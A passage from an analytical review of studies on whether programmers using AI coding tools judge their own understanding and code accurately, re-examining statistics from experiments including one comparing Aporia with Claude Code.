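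The recordings show which checks people made, but not how closely they read. For example, two people could both run the tests once when only one of them had read the method first. How closely people read may matter more than which checks they make. After writing code in the Copilot experiment described in *Faster but Not Wiser*, participants with higher comprehension went back to look at code about 4.7 times as often as those with lower comprehension.

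In an unplanned analysis, the researchers also explored whether understanding depended on how people used the chat. They measured reliance by the share of lines in the finished method that had also appeared in the chat's answers. As a rough sign of low engagement with the task, they used the share of words that participants had copied from the task description into their prompts. People who scored higher on either measure tended to take more time per error, and those who scored high on both took even longer than the separate effects would suggest. The pattern resembles an exploratory finding from the website experiment, where students who named specific code in their prompts understood their games better than most.

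Participants who considered themselves more proficient with AI tools also took longer per error. Each extra point on that 5-point scale was associated with an estimated increase of about 35% in time. Skill at getting code from a model may have little to do with understanding it, or frequent users may have got into the habit of reading less. The analysis included only 35 AI-assisted programs, one per person, so the association could be noise. Participants also chose how to use the chat, and those already struggling with a task may have copied more as a result.

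In the interviews, several participants described how they limit what they delegate to AI. Seven ask for smaller pieces of code at a time, six spend extra time studying the code they get, and seven avoid AI for hobby projects or when they want to learn something. Eleven are more comfortable delegating when the task is simple, unimportant or easy to check. These choices depend on judging in advance how much understanding a task will require, an ability the experiment did not test.

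Oertel and colleagues point out that a stronger model could change the results in either direction. If the code is right the first time, people have less reason to work through it and may understand it less. But a better model might also produce code that is easier to follow. Eight participants, mostly the less experienced ones, blamed their difficulties on generated code that was not what they had expected, with unfamiliar functions or needless detail. The experiment also did not cover coding agents, whose users may never handle the code.

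The paper shows that heavy users of the chat tended to search more slowly. It does not show whether they had given their code lower ratings beforehand, which is the most useful missing result for self-assessment.

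## Studies in which confidence did not match performance

In the website and planted-error experiments, programmers who rated their understanding higher also tended to do better when tested. Other studies seem to show that people who work with AI are more confident than their results justify, but few of them tested programmers' understanding of their code. One used logic problems, another graded code for security, and some did not measure performance at all.

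### Guessing one's own score on logic problems

The clearest evidence of overconfidence comes from a study that did not involve programming. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had adults in the United States solve 20 multiple-choice problems from the Law School Admission Test and then guess how many they got right. Both numbers are out of 20, so the bias is the average guess minus the average score.

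The problems appeared next to a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4o, and participants had to send it at least one message about each problem. In the second experiment, another group worked without AI.

| Group | People | Actual score | Guessed score | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, with ChatGPT | 246 | 12.98 | 16.50 | +3.52 |
| Experiment 2, with ChatGPT | 245 | 13.31 | 17.13 | +3.82 |
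| Experiment 2, without AI | 207 | 9.71 | 13.62 | +3.91 |

The first experiment compared ChatGPT users with 3,543 people from an earlier study who had solved the same problems unaided and averaged 9.45. The ChatGPT users scored about 3.5 points higher. They also overestimated their scores by about 3.5 points, which the paper rounds up to four.

The second experiment had its own comparison group, and participants could earn a bonus for guessing their scores accurately. People with ChatGPT scored 3.6 points higher than people without it, but both groups overestimated their scores by almost four points.

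Koch says this research shows that the gap between self-assessment and performance widens with AI. The first experiment fits that description, since the researchers' statistical model put the bias at about twice its level in the earlier study. But the model showed no clear difference in the second experiment, which is the better comparison because it recruited people together and gave them the same incentive. However, the researchers excluded 43 of the 250 people without AI and only 5 of the 250 with it, mostly for finishing too quickly.

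Much of the overconfidence may have been about ChatGPT. After the first experiment, participants guessed on average that ChatGPT would have solved 17.7 of the problems on its own, but it averaged 13.65 over 100 runs. About 59% of participants described relying on it heavily, copying in the questions without examining its answers. For them, guessing their own score largely meant guessing ChatGPT's. The equivalent for a programmer would be guessing how many tests her AI-written program will pass, which she could do well or badly whether or not she understood the code.

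Participants who guessed higher also tended to do somewhat better. Among ChatGPT users, the correlation between guess and score was 0.32 in the first experiment and 0.34 in the second. The correlation might have been higher if their scores had varied more, but many scored close to what ChatGPT would have scored by itself.

Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. In the second experiment, a participant's confidence in a randomly chosen right answer was higher than in a randomly chosen wrong one about 62% of the time with ChatGPT and 61% without it. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, the figure would be 50%. People were poor at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, but ChatGPT did not make them noticeably worse at it.

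These experiments also bear on the popular claim that AI makes the least able people the most overconfident. Without AI, people with low scores tend to overestimate themselves more than people with high scores, a pattern known as the Dunning–Kruger effect. Fernandes and colleagues modelled it like this:

- share of problems solved = Φ(skill)
- share people think they solved = Φ((skill + b) / σ)

The function Φ turns a skill of any size into a share between 0 and 1. A positive b raises everyone's guess. The term σ stands for how poorly people can perceive their own skill. When σ is above 1, guesses vary less than skill does, so people with low scores overestimate themselves by more.

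In the second experiment, b was 0.75 without AI and 0.63 with it, and σ was 1.53 without AI and 1.13 with it. The researchers could not distinguish 1.13 from 1, and concluded that the Dunning–Kruger effect disappears when people use AI. However, the published estimates imply similar guesses for both groups (calculated here). Someone who solved 6 problems would guess about 11 with or without ChatGPT, and someone who solved 16 would guess about 17 without it and 18 with it. The lowest-scoring quarter of ChatGPT users also overestimated themselves more than the highest-scoring quarter did, so it seems safer to conclude that the effect weakened.

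People who said they knew more about the technical side of AI overestimated themselves slightly more, with a correlation of about 0.2 in both experiments. Similarly, Oertel and colleagues found that participants who considered themselves proficient with AI tools took longer to find errors.

However, people sometimes underestimate their performance. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a final test worth six points. On average they underestimated themselves in all five conditions, by 0.93 of a point in the group without AI and by 0.53 in the group with AI and no further intervention. The differences between conditions were not statistically significant. The direction of bias can change from one task to another, so the four-point overestimate for logic problems may not carry over to questions about code. Koch also calls for researchers to repeat such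 experiments with coding tasks.

### Programmers who thought their code was secure

An early experiment with programmers found a mismatch between confidence and results, but it measured confidence in the security of their code rather than in their understanding of it. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) gave 47 participants, most of them undergraduates, up to two hours for tasks in Python, JavaScript and C. One task was to write a function that opens files only from a permitted folder, and another was to add a student's name and age to a database. The researchers randomly assigned 33 participants to have an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model and 14 to work without one. Everyone could search the web and knew that the tasks related to security.

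Two raters graded the security of each solution. On four of the five tasks analysed, people with the assistant wrote insecure solutions more often than people without it. Yet those with the assistant were more likely to believe their code was secure.

Participants did not predict a score, so the result does not show how overconfident either group was. If both groups used the questionnaire in the same way, the result does show a difference in bias, because the group with more confidence and worse results must lean further toward overconfidence however the answers are converted into scores. A comparison between groups cannot show ranking accuracy, meaning whether the more confident people within each group wrote safer code.

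The result also does not show that people misjudged their understanding. A participant might build the database command by joining text to the student's name and be able to explain every line, without knowing that someone could type a command in place of a name and alter the table.

The experiment's comparison group had only 14 people, and Codex is older than ChatGPT, so the rate of insecure code is weak evidence about current tools. The finding about confidence has more support, because people in the more recent experiment with AI-written assertions were also confident in judgments of correctness that were often wrong.

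Prather and colleagues (2024), in *The Widening Gap*, looked more directly at how beginners judge themselves. They observed 21 novices working on an introductory programming problem with AI tools, tracked their eye movements and interviewed them. Twenty finished the problem. Some used AI to speed up writing code they already had in mind, but those who struggled often thought they had done better than they had. The researchers inferred this bias from observations and interviews and did not compare predicted scores with actual ones, so its size is unknown.

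*Three Years with Classroom AI in Introductory Programming* (2026) followed three yearly cohorts in a Python course. Early students tended to have short exchanges in which they asked the AI for an implementation, while later students worked in several steps and used it more to check their code. Assignment and final grades stayed broadly similar. The study did not compare students' confidence with their scores, so it does not show whether later students judged their own performance more accurately.

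### Two answers from the same questionnaire

*New Kid in the Classroom* (Rojas-Galeano, 2025) describes a two-part exam taken by 20 students in an introductory Java course at the District University of Bogotá. In the first part, students had 90 minutes to build a complete application with any AI tool they liked. A week later, they had 30 minutes to extend it without AI. In the next class, they filled in an anonymous questionnaire about both parts. The paper reports a correlation, but it is not evidence of how students' confidence related to their performance.

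Rojas-Galeano, Tejada and Marmolejo-Ramos (2025), in *Between Tool and Trouble*, appear to describe the same exam in more detail. The application managed a cinema's listings. Each student then received a short, randomly chosen extension task, such as searching a list of objects or updating some of them, and had to add a button to trigger the new feature. The computers were offline and phones lay face down on the desks.

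The reported correlation is 0.58 (p = 0.008). It relates the answers to two of the questions:

- whether the student had been able to solve the second exercise without AI
- whether the second part had been easier than the first

Students answered both questions after the exam, on a scale from "nothing" to "completely". Those who felt they had managed the extension also tended to find that part easier, but neither answer measures performance. Measuring whether the programs were correct was not a main aim of the study, and the paper reports no scores for the extensions. The correlation therefore cannot show whether students over- or underestimated their performance, or whether the more confident students did better.

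Rojas-Galeano suggests that the pattern reflects actual performance, and that students who succeeded alone felt less strain. That may be true, but a student who wrongly believed she had solved the exercise could also have found it easy.

A later paper, *The Vibe-Check Protocol* (Aiersilan, 2026), proposes ways of measuring what students learn when AI writes their code, and cites the Bogotá exam as evidence of an illusion of competence. It correctly describes the correlation as one between two self-reports, but says the second was about how difficult the task was, when students were asked how easy it was. It also claims that students who rated their understanding highly while using AI performed significantly worse on their own. The original study has no performance scores that could support this, and students answered the questionnaire after both parts of the exam, so they did not rate their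 understanding during the AI-assisted part.

The original paper's claim that students' confidence "dropped significantly" in the part without AI similarly goes beyond the evidence. The paper gives no statistical test, and its tables show that seven students described high confidence in the AI's code and seven described high confidence when working without AI. The two questions also asked about different things, since a student can trust the AI's code but doubt that she could change it herself.

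The remaining evidence comes from observation and students' comments. Rojas-Galeano and colleagues report that instructors saw students struggle visibly with the extension, while the students described it as moderately difficult. Instructors also saw heavier use of AI than students later reported. These observations may point to a real bias, but the paper doesn't say how many students struggled. The students were also aware of their difficulties. More than half reported only moderate success without AI, and just three said they had solved the exercise completely. One wrote, "You think you understood how the code worked", and explained that they had found otherwise when they tried to write it alone.

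The instructors could have used the exam to measure calibration by asking students before the second part to predict how many requirements they would complete, then comparing the predictions with the results. The questionnaire was handed out afterward and was anonymous, so its answers could not be matched to individual students' marks.

### Surveys without a test

Larger surveys can show what correlates with confidence, but not whether that confidence is accurate. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) analysed 527 accounts from scientists and other researchers who write code, nearly all in the United States. Respondents described a recent task they had used AI for and how they had decided whether the output was acceptable. They then rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were in evaluating the output, in doing the task without AI, and in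 the tool's ability to do it.

About 53% reported running the code, 23% inspecting its output and 19% reading it. Only about 3% mentioned automated tests, and 2% review by another person. The number of different checking methods people reported had almost no relation to their confidence in evaluating the output:

| What the researchers compared with confidence in evaluating AI output | Correlation |
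|---|---|
| Number of checking methods reported | 0.05 |
| Confidence in doing the task alone | 0.30 |
| Confidence in the tool | 0.33 |

The last two kinds of confidence were uncorrelated (0.02), so a tendency to give high ratings to everything does not fully explain the pattern. Together they account for about a fifth of the variation in people's confidence in their evaluations (calculated here from the correlations). The number of methods accounts for less than 1%.

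People in the survey may have felt sure of their judgment because they liked the tool rather than because they had checked its work. That would be worrying, but the survey does not establish it. The number of checking methods a person mentioned is a crude measure of care, because one comparison with a known result can reveal more than both running the code and glancing at a graph. About half of the accounts mentioned only one method, so there was little variation to relate to anything else. People may also have done checks they did not think worth mentioning.

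People who are confident that they could do the task alone might have good reason to be confident in evaluating the result. Someone who has written many programs to merge datasets is probably better at spotting a bad merge. Confidence in the tool is a weaker reason, since a reliable tool does not make its user a better judge. But some respondents may have taken the question about evaluation to mean how sure they were that the output was right. If so, it would be reasonable for them to base their answer on trust in a reliable tool.

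Only a test could distinguish between these possibilities. The researchers could have given respondents AI-written programs with known faults and checked whether the more confident respondents found more of the faults. Without such a test, the correlations show only how respondents' opinions relate to each other and to what they remember doing.

In the survey, people were also more confident about evaluating graphs than other output, and less confident about evaluating fixes for errors. One respondent described checking a graph as "literally visually validated". But a graph can look right when the calculation behind it is wrong, so testing people on graphs might well reveal overconfidence.

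Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, surveyed 116 professional developers in Bangladesh and watched 14 developers build an application with their own AI tools. In the survey, 108 respondents (93.1%) agreed that AI had solved a problem for them that they could not explain afterward.

The figure shows that the experience is common among these developers, but not how often each of them has it. Someone who has used AI every day for two years could agree because of a single incident. A developer might also understand a solution without being able to explain it.

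This survey measured neither confidence nor performance for any particular piece of code, so it cannot show whether the two matched. Suppose two developers both agree with the statement. One knew at the time that she did not understand the solution and would have rated her understanding 1 out of 5. The other was sure he understood it until a colleague asked him how it worked. Only his rating would have been wrong, but both give the same answer in the survey. A developer who had never noticed that she could not explain her code would have to disagree with the statement, because agreeing requires some awareness of one's own limits.

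Nearly everyone in the survey (99.1%) had also accepted AI-written code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. This figure at least concerns actual errors, but it does not show how confident the developers were when they accepted the code, or how much of the code they accepted was sound. Developers who reported reading code carefully also reported accepting fewer bugs, which is encouraging, but this again relates two self-reports.

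### Whether these findings conflict with the earlier ones

The studies had people judge different things, and most could not measure either bias or ranking accuracy in programmers' understanding:

| Study | What people judged | What the judgment was set against | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fernandes and colleagues | How many logic problems they had solved | The number they had solved | Bias and ranking accuracy |
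| Perry and colleagues | Whether their code was secure | Raters' grades for security | A difference in bias between groups |
| Prather and colleagues | How well they had done | Observations and interviews | Signs of bias, but not its size |
| Rojas-Galeano | Whether they had solved a task alone | How easy they found it | Neither |
| O'Brien and colleagues | How well they could evaluate AI output | Reported checks and other ratings | Neither |
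| Latif and colleagues | Whether AI had solved something they could not explain | Nothing | Neither |

None of these results contradicts the finding that programmers with higher self-ratings tended to understand their code better. On the logic problems, people overestimated themselves as a group, but the more confident among them still tended to do better. The same could be true in the website and planted-error experiments, which could not measure bias.

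A real contradiction would require a study in which programmers rated their understanding of their own code and took a test on it, and their ratings were unrelated to their scores. The table contains no such study.

The studies disagree about how AI affects confidence. Perry and colleagues' participants were more confident with an assistant, while Balepur and colleagues' students rated themselves lower with an agent, and Oertel and colleagues' participants tended to rate themselves lower for AI-assisted code. Much of this disagreement may arise because the studies asked different questions. A programmer who believes that an AI tool is better at security than she is could be more confident that its code is secure because she did not write it, and less confident that she understands it for the same reason.

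The struggling novices Prather and colleagues observed are harder to fit into this pattern, because they seem to have misjudged their own ability as well as the tool's. But a correlation can easily hold across a whole group even if a few people in it are badly wrong about themselves.

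## Confidence before and after a guided review: Aporia and Claude Code

In *Decision-Oriented Programming with APORIA*, Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues (2026) had 14 programmers rate their confidence in their code before and after answering questions about it. Comparing the two ratings shows whether confidence changed after a closer look at the code, which a single rating can't show. Each programmer did this once after working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and once after working with Aporia, a tool the researchers had built around Claude Code. With Aporia, the programmers described their code more accurately and their second ratings followed their first ones more closely, but neither result shows whether their confidence was justified.

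With Claude Code, the user usually states a goal, the agent writes a plan for reaching it, and the user approves the plan or asks for changes. Approving is the easiest option, and in a long plan the user can overlook a choice they would have cared about. In the paper's example, a conference organiser wants to restrict who can see the details of submitted papers. The plan includes hiding reviewers' names from authors, and he approves it without noticing that he could also have hidden authors' names from reviewers.

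Aporia presents such choices as yes/no questions, for example "Should reviewer identities be hidden from authors?" It shows five at a time, with arguments for each answer and links to the relevant code. The answers go into an editable list called the Decision Bank, where users can also add their own decisions. Aporia then writes tests for each decision. When the user asks for the feature, Aporia changes the code and runs those tests.

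Six of the participants were professional software engineers, six were graduate students and two were undergraduates. All of them used coding agents at least a few times a week. They worked on a small web application for managing a conference. One task was to control which users could see which information about a paper, and the other was to give organisers a filtered and ranked list of possible reviewers. Both tasks left many choices open. Each participant did one task with each assistant and had 25 minutes per task. The researchers varied the order of the tasks and the assistants. Both assistants ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so a difference between models can't explain the results.

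### The survey between the two ratings

After each task, participants filled in a survey without access to their code or the running application:

1. They rated how confident they were that the code matched their intent.
2. They listed up to three design decisions that had shaped it. For each one, they said what had made them realise there was a decision to make, and rated who had made it, from 1 ("entirely myself") to 5 ("entirely the assistant").
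3. They described the policies in their code. For the access task, this meant stating which users could see which information about a paper, and when.
4. They chose up to two ways in which they had checked that the code carried out those policies.
5. They rated their confidence again.

The three middle steps are the guided review. The order resembles that of the experiments on the illusion of explanatory depth, but participants in those experiments rated how well they understood something, while these programmers rated whether the code did what they wanted. These ratings can move in opposite directions, because a programmer who notices that the agent ignored one of her wishes understands the code better but has less reason to think it does what she wanted.

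The survey asked about decisions because an agent's user makes only some of them. Anthropic used a classifier to list the meaningful decisions in Claude Code sessions, and the classifier attributed about 70% of the planning decisions to the user, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. For example, a programmer can decide that outsiders must not see a paper and leave the agent to choose where the code enforces this. If the agent misses a place, she will still remember her own decision correctly, even though the code doesn't fully enforce it.

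### Comparing the descriptions with the code

For example, one participant ended their answer about the access task with "Unrelated users can see nothing". By "unrelated users", they meant people who were not organisers, authors or reviewers. The code did block these people from most of the information about a paper, but it let them open the PDF.

The researchers split each answer into small policies, such as whether reviewers can see authors' names, and separately recorded what the submitted code did. Each cell in this table gives that participant's description, with the code's behaviour in brackets where it differed or where the participant had left it out.

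| Can they see... | Organisers | Authors | Reviewers | Unrelated users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the PDF? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No (code: yes) |
| the paper's status? | Yes | Yes | Not described (code: yes) | No |
| the authors' names? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| the reviewers' names? | Yes | Yes | Not described (code: yes) | No |
| the reviews? | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The participant described 18 of the 20 policies and was right about 17 of them. This is a good result by the share of correct policies, but that measure gives every policy the same weight, and the single error would let a stranger read unpublished papers.

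The error was easy to make because a web application can deliver a page and a file through separate pieces of code. This made-up sketch has the same kind of hole:

```python
def paper_page(user, paper):
    if not may_view(user, paper):
        return "Access denied"
    return show_details(user, paper)

def paper_pdf(user, paper):
    return paper.pdf_file      # no check on who is asking
```

A stranger who opens the paper's page sees "Access denied", but one who requests the PDF's URL directly gets the file. Someone who tried only the page would conclude that the access rule worked. With both assistants, trying the application by hand was the most common way to check the code.

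Participants had similar trouble with the reviewer task. One wrote that authors couldn't review their own papers but could review other people's, and that nobody could review a paper from their own university. The code did enforce the university rule, but the researchers' record of the code also lists a rule against reviewers who were authors on other papers. The participant didn't mention that the code sorted reviewers alphabetically.

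Across all 14 participants, the descriptions were more accurate with Aporia:

| | Aporia | Claude Code | Modelled ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies described, on average | 10.93 | 10.43 | Not given (p = 0.68) |
| Described policies that conflicted with the code | 4.7% | 12.1% | 0.21 (0.08 to 0.55) |
| Described policies that matched the code | 94% | 88% | 1.14 (1.06 to 1.23) |
| Behaviours left out, on average | 1.71 | 2.57 | 0.67 (0.40 to 1.12) |

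The rows for conflicts and matches are nearly the same result measured in opposite ways, so they shouldn't count as two findings. The difference in behaviours left out was not significant (p = 0.124). Participants made fewer false statements with Aporia, but the study doesn't establish that they noticed more of what their code did.

The size of the improvement is less certain than its direction. The paper's claim of a fivefold reduction comes from a risk ratio of 0.21, which means that a described policy was 79% less likely to be wrong with Aporia. But the raw error rates, 4.7% with Aporia and 12.1% with Claude Code, give a ratio of 0.39, a reduction of about 61%. The ratio of 0.21 comes from a statistical model that adjusts for the task and for which assistant came first. This adjustment makes a surprisingly large difference, given that the researchers had varied both to keep the comparison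 balanced. The unadjusted ratio is still within the model's interval.

That interval is probably too narrow. As the paper describes it, the model has no term for the participant, so it treats the policies in one person's description as independent evidence, even though a single misunderstanding about reviewers could make several of them wrong. The averages imply roughly 7 wrong policies in total with Aporia and 18 with Claude Code (calculated here), so two or three people with unusually poor descriptions could account for much of the gap.

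Turning free text into a grid also takes judgment. The participant in the access example wrote that authors could see everything "except pending reviews". This could mean that authors see reviews once they are final, which would fit the researchers' "conditional" category, but the researchers recorded a plain "no". The paper does not report how often two coders agreed on an answer, or whether they knew which assistant the participant had used.

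### More accurate beliefs or more obedient code

A programmer's description of her code can become more accurate because she understands the code better, or because the code does what she already believed it did. Suppose two programmers both decide that unrelated users should see nothing, and neither reads the code. If only the first programmer's agent protects the PDF, both will still write the same sentence in the survey, based on what they decided, but only the first programmer's will be accurate.

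Aporia could have both improved people's understanding and made the code match their answers more closely. Its questions made people think about policies, and its tests checked the code against their answers. Claude Code produced tests for only five participants, four of whom had to ask for them. The paper describes 94% of the matching policies as "successfully implemented", wording that fits an improvement in the code at least as well as an improvement in people's understanding.

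The difference may not matter much to someone responsible for the code when she finishes it, because a true belief about who can see a paper is useful however she came by it. The difference matters more later, when somebody changes the code without the tests or when she has to find out why a rule has stopped working. To separate the two effects, researchers could give users of both assistants the same finished program, one that departs from their decisions in the same ways, and see who notices.

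Aporia's questions also overlap heavily with the survey's. For example, "Should reviewer identities be hidden from authors?" covers one cell of the access grid. Aporia users had therefore practised for the description and had seen their answers collected in a list. This practice is a benefit if it helps people remember the rules, but it means the survey favours Aporia more than questions about another aspect of the code would have.

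The survey also asked only what the code did, not how it did it. In *Beyond the Prompt* (Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen, 2026), ten experienced developers used GitHub Copilot with the same Claude model to add features to an unfamiliar web application of about 67,000 lines. After each task, they explained how they had approached it and how their solution worked. Three AI models graded each explanation, and at least two had to agree on a grade. The models compared the account of the solution with the submitted code, and a high grade required a correct account of the mechanism, such as where the data went or what triggered a change.

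One of the ten developers passed 112 of the 136 automated tests but scored 0 out of 14 for explanation. Another passed only 31 tests but scored 10. The other eight were either above the middle of the group on both measures or below it on both. The developer who scored 0 said, "No understanding; I didn't really look at any files." The explanation score is consistent with that self-assessment, although anyone who declines to explain anything will score 0 whatever they know. Qiao and colleagues did not collect confidence ratings, so their study can't show how common such frankness is.

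A developer like that might do well on the Aporia survey, because someone can know that reviewers can't see authors' names without knowing which function hides them. The description grid therefore doesn't measure how well a programmer could repair the code.

### What the two correlations measure

To see whether the review had changed participants' confidence, Kasibatla and colleagues compared the ratings from before and after it using Spearman's correlation, which depends only on the order of the ratings. The correlation was 0.70 with Aporia (p = 0.005) and 0.26 with Claude Code (p = 0.37). They concluded that confidence hardly shifted with Aporia, because participants had already been reflecting while they worked, and that it was more variable with Claude Code. In the heading above this result, they describe participants as having a "significantly more thorough understanding" with Aporia.

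These correlations measure how stable people's confidence was, not how much they understood. The study measured thoroughness directly by counting the policies people described and the policies they left out, and neither count differed significantly between the assistants.

The correlations also don't show whether people became more or less confident, since they would stay the same if everyone's second rating were a point lower. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against using correlations to measure agreement between two sets of ratings. In one of its examples, two raters' scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 even though they differed systematically, in one direction for low scores and in the other for high ones.

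A correlation can also be low when most people's ratings stay the same. Suppose that 14 programmers rate their confidence from 1 to 5, and that seven start at 5 and seven at 4. After the review, two of the fives become fours and three of the fours become fives. Nine ratings stay the same, the other five change by one point, and the average rises slightly, from 4.50 to 4.57. The correlation is only 0.29, close to the real figure for Claude Code.

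A low correlation can therefore occur because the first ratings were close together, which is common when people rate code that seems to work. In the planted-error experiment, most programmers gave their own code the top rating. If participants' first ratings were closer together with Claude Code than with Aporia, the same small changes would lower the correlation much more with Claude Code. Checking this would require the average change and the spread of each set of ratings, but the paper reports neither.

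### Whether the two correlations differ

The paper treats one correlation as significant and the other as not, and contrasts the assistants on that basis. *cocor* (Diedenhofen and Musch, 2015), an article about software for comparing correlations, describes this as a common fallacy. A significant correlation in one condition and a non-significant one in another don't show that the two correlations differ, because that requires testing the difference itself.

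A statistician's blog post, *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), makes the same point about p-values in general, with similar numbers. Two runs of the same experiment can easily give p = 0.005 and p = 0.2, because the estimates behind those values are only 1.1 standard errors apart.

A rough test is easy to do from the published figures. It converts each correlation r to a quantity whose uncertainty depends only on the number of people:

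z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

Fisher's transformation converts the correlations of 0.70 and 0.26 to 0.867 and 0.266, a difference of 0.601. With 14 people in each condition, the standard error of the difference is √(1/11 + 1/11), or 0.426. The difference is 1.41 standard errors, for a p-value of about 0.16 (calculated here). If confidence were equally stable with both assistants, about one such study in six would show a gap at least this large.

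The same method gives 95% intervals for the correlations of about 0.27 to 0.90 with Aporia and −0.31 to 0.69 with Claude Code. Stability with Claude Code could be as high as the estimate for Aporia or absent.

This test is approximate. It was designed for ordinary correlations and slightly understates the uncertainty of Spearman's. It also treats the two conditions as separate groups, although the same 14 people took part in both. Diedenhofen and Musch list tests for that situation, but these require the four correlations between ratings in one condition and ratings in the other, which the paper does not report. People who are confident with one assistant are probably also confident with the other, which would make such a test somewhat more sensitive than the one used here. If all four correlations were 0.4, for example, the p-value would be about 0.13 (calculated here). Aporia may well make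 confidence more stable, but 14 people are too few to establish that with this kind of comparison.

### Doubts after Claude Code, quick approvals in Aporia

Participants' spoken comments during the survey are better evidence of a difference. Seven of the 14 voiced doubts when describing the code they had produced with Claude Code, and the researchers observed no such doubts with Aporia. If doubts were equally likely with either assistant, all seven would involve the same assistant only about 1.6% of the time (sign test calculated for this report). However, the researchers found this pattern while sorting through transcripts and knew which assistant each person had used, so this figure overstates the strength of the evidence.

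Some of these doubts were about specific gaps. One participant realised that a paper passes through several statuses, before and after submission, and that each type of user might need different access at each stage, and added, "I was not careful enough to approve the plan." Another said they should have spent more time, and wondered whether reviewers could see one another's reviews. A third thought of some decisions only while filling in the form.

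These programmers doubted specific things about the code they were describing, unlike the people who rated their understanding of snow lower after explaining a zipper. The review seems to have helped some of them find gaps in their understanding. Such doubts are useful because a programmer who wonders whether reviewers can see one another's reviews knows what to check next. In the experiment, she couldn't check before giving her second rating because the survey withheld the code. The review may therefore have changed her rating more than it would have in ordinary work, where she could look at the code.

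Participants may have had few doubts with Aporia because they had already dealt with them, though there is also a less favourable explanation. Nine of the 14 said Aporia had raised considerations they hadn't thought of, and one estimated that without it they would have missed at least five of their decisions. Another had assumed that organisers were also the reviewers, and realised while answering the questions that these were separate roles. Three participants went back and changed a decision.

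But answering a question takes less thought than coming up with one, and can take almost none. One participant admitted to "just kind of clicking yes on the assistant for some of them". The same person added a rule excluding reviewers who had mentored or funded a paper's authors, although the application held no information about mentoring or funding. The Decision Bank lists a rule like that alongside the ones that work, and someone could easily include it when describing what the code does.

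Another participant accepted a limit of three reviewers per paper, which they would normally have rejected, because Aporia showed that the existing code already had it. That may have been sensible, but it also shows that the evidence displayed with a question can determine how someone answers.

In early trials of Aporia, people had to write out their answers. The researchers chose yes/no questions instead because they found that this format balanced effort and expressiveness better. However, people can answer a yes/no question with little thought, and the researchers counted every answer as a decision. By that count, participants made about three times as many decisions with Aporia as with Claude Code. The researchers also acknowledge that splitting Claude Code users' messages into comparable decisions was partly subjective.

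Someone who had clicked "yes" throughout could give the same high confidence rating before and after the survey, whether or not her confidence was justified. The list of decisions would make the description easy to write, and the survey would not reveal any fault in the code.

Several comments suggest that participants' confidence came from the process more than from the code. One participant said of Aporia, before there was any code to judge, "I feel more confident a priori, before the agent even does anything." Another trusted the process because the questions kept matching what they would have done themselves. The paper says that the range of Aporia's questions led to "more calibrated confidence" and quotes a participant who would be "pretty confident" after answering them. That quotation shows that the participant felt confident, but it doesn't show whether the confidence was calibrated.

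### Tests that few people read

Aporia's tests gave participants another reason for confidence, in principle a good one because the tests ran against the actual code. Five participants used them to decide what to try in the application. But 11 of the 14 said they did not always engage with either assistant's tests, and one saw the tests as a way for the agent to check itself. Participants rated Aporia's tests 3.3 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 4.4 for the Decision Bank.

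A generated test checks the code against the agent's interpretation of a decision. If the agent takes "unrelated users can see nothing" to refer only to the paper's page, the test may pass even though those users can still open the PDF. Aporia sometimes found flaws in its own tests, but the researchers did not let it edit them, to preserve the user's intent.

People who did look at the tests often relied on the short plain-language comments above them, which one person found "very clear about what's happening". But in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, where Python programmers judged AI-written assertions, poor explanations reduced the odds of a correct judgment by about 42% while making programmers more confident. Nobody has checked whether Aporia's comments have this effect, but a comment that describes a test wrongly could make a programmer confident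 in a way that reflection wouldn't correct, because she has no reason to doubt the comment.

Qiao and colleagues studied ten developers and distinguished asking an agent to check its work from checking it oneself. The five developers who gave weaker explanations asked the agent for checks in 21.9% of their prompts, compared with 15.2% for the other five. That difference is small for a group of ten, and it doesn't show that delegating the checks harmed anyone's understanding. But it suggests treating the two kinds of checking separately when judging how much of a programmer's confidence comes from what she has seen herself.

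### Whether anyone's confidence was justified

The review brought out doubts in half of the participants after they had used Claude Code, and it may have changed the order of their confidence ratings more than it did with Aporia. The paper doesn't report the average first or second rating for either assistant, so readers can't tell whether the review lowered confidence, raised it, or raised it for some participants and lowered it for others. It also doesn't report whether the more confident participants described their code more accurately.

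The closest averages are for a different question, on a standard workload questionnaire. Participants rated their success at 3.71 with Aporia and 3.50 with Claude Code, a difference that was not significant. Since they felt about equally successful with both, they might not have noticed that a larger share of what they wrote about their code was wrong with Claude Code. But people can feel successful at a task without believing that they can describe the result, and a study of this size could easily miss a moderate difference in these ratings.

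Nadia Polikarpova, one of the researchers, had listed the missing question in the slides for a March 2026 talk, *co-active ai-assisted programming* (Polikarpova, 2026). She asks there whether Aporia promotes "appropriate trust in the code". She also reports an earlier experiment in which her group did compare belief with fact, testing a tool that displays a program's values while it runs. Six participants without the tool misjudged whether their solution was correct, and none with it did.

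The Aporia study collected most of the data needed for a similar comparison. Each of its 28 sessions produced two confidence ratings and a count of right and wrong policies. The researchers could report the average change in confidence for each assistant and check whether the second rating matched accuracy more closely than the first. If it did, the review would have improved people's judgment of their code. They could also check whether the seven people who voiced doubts were the ones whose descriptions contained errors. If they were, Claude Code users' less stable confidence would be a good sign, because the review would have raised doubts in the people who had made errors.

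The answers would be imprecise because the Aporia descriptions contained only about seven wrong policies in total. At least half of the participants probably made no errors, so confidence ratings would have few errors to predict. A comparison group would also help, because part of any fall in confidence might come from being asked twice, as seems to have happened in the experiments by Meyers and colleagues.

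Even the full data couldn't show overconfidence, because the ratings were not predictions of a score. One way to fix this would be to ask participants, after they described their policies, how many of those statements they expected to be true of the code. With Claude Code, they described between ten and eleven policies on average, and about one in eight was wrong, so a well-calibrated group would have expected about nine to be right.

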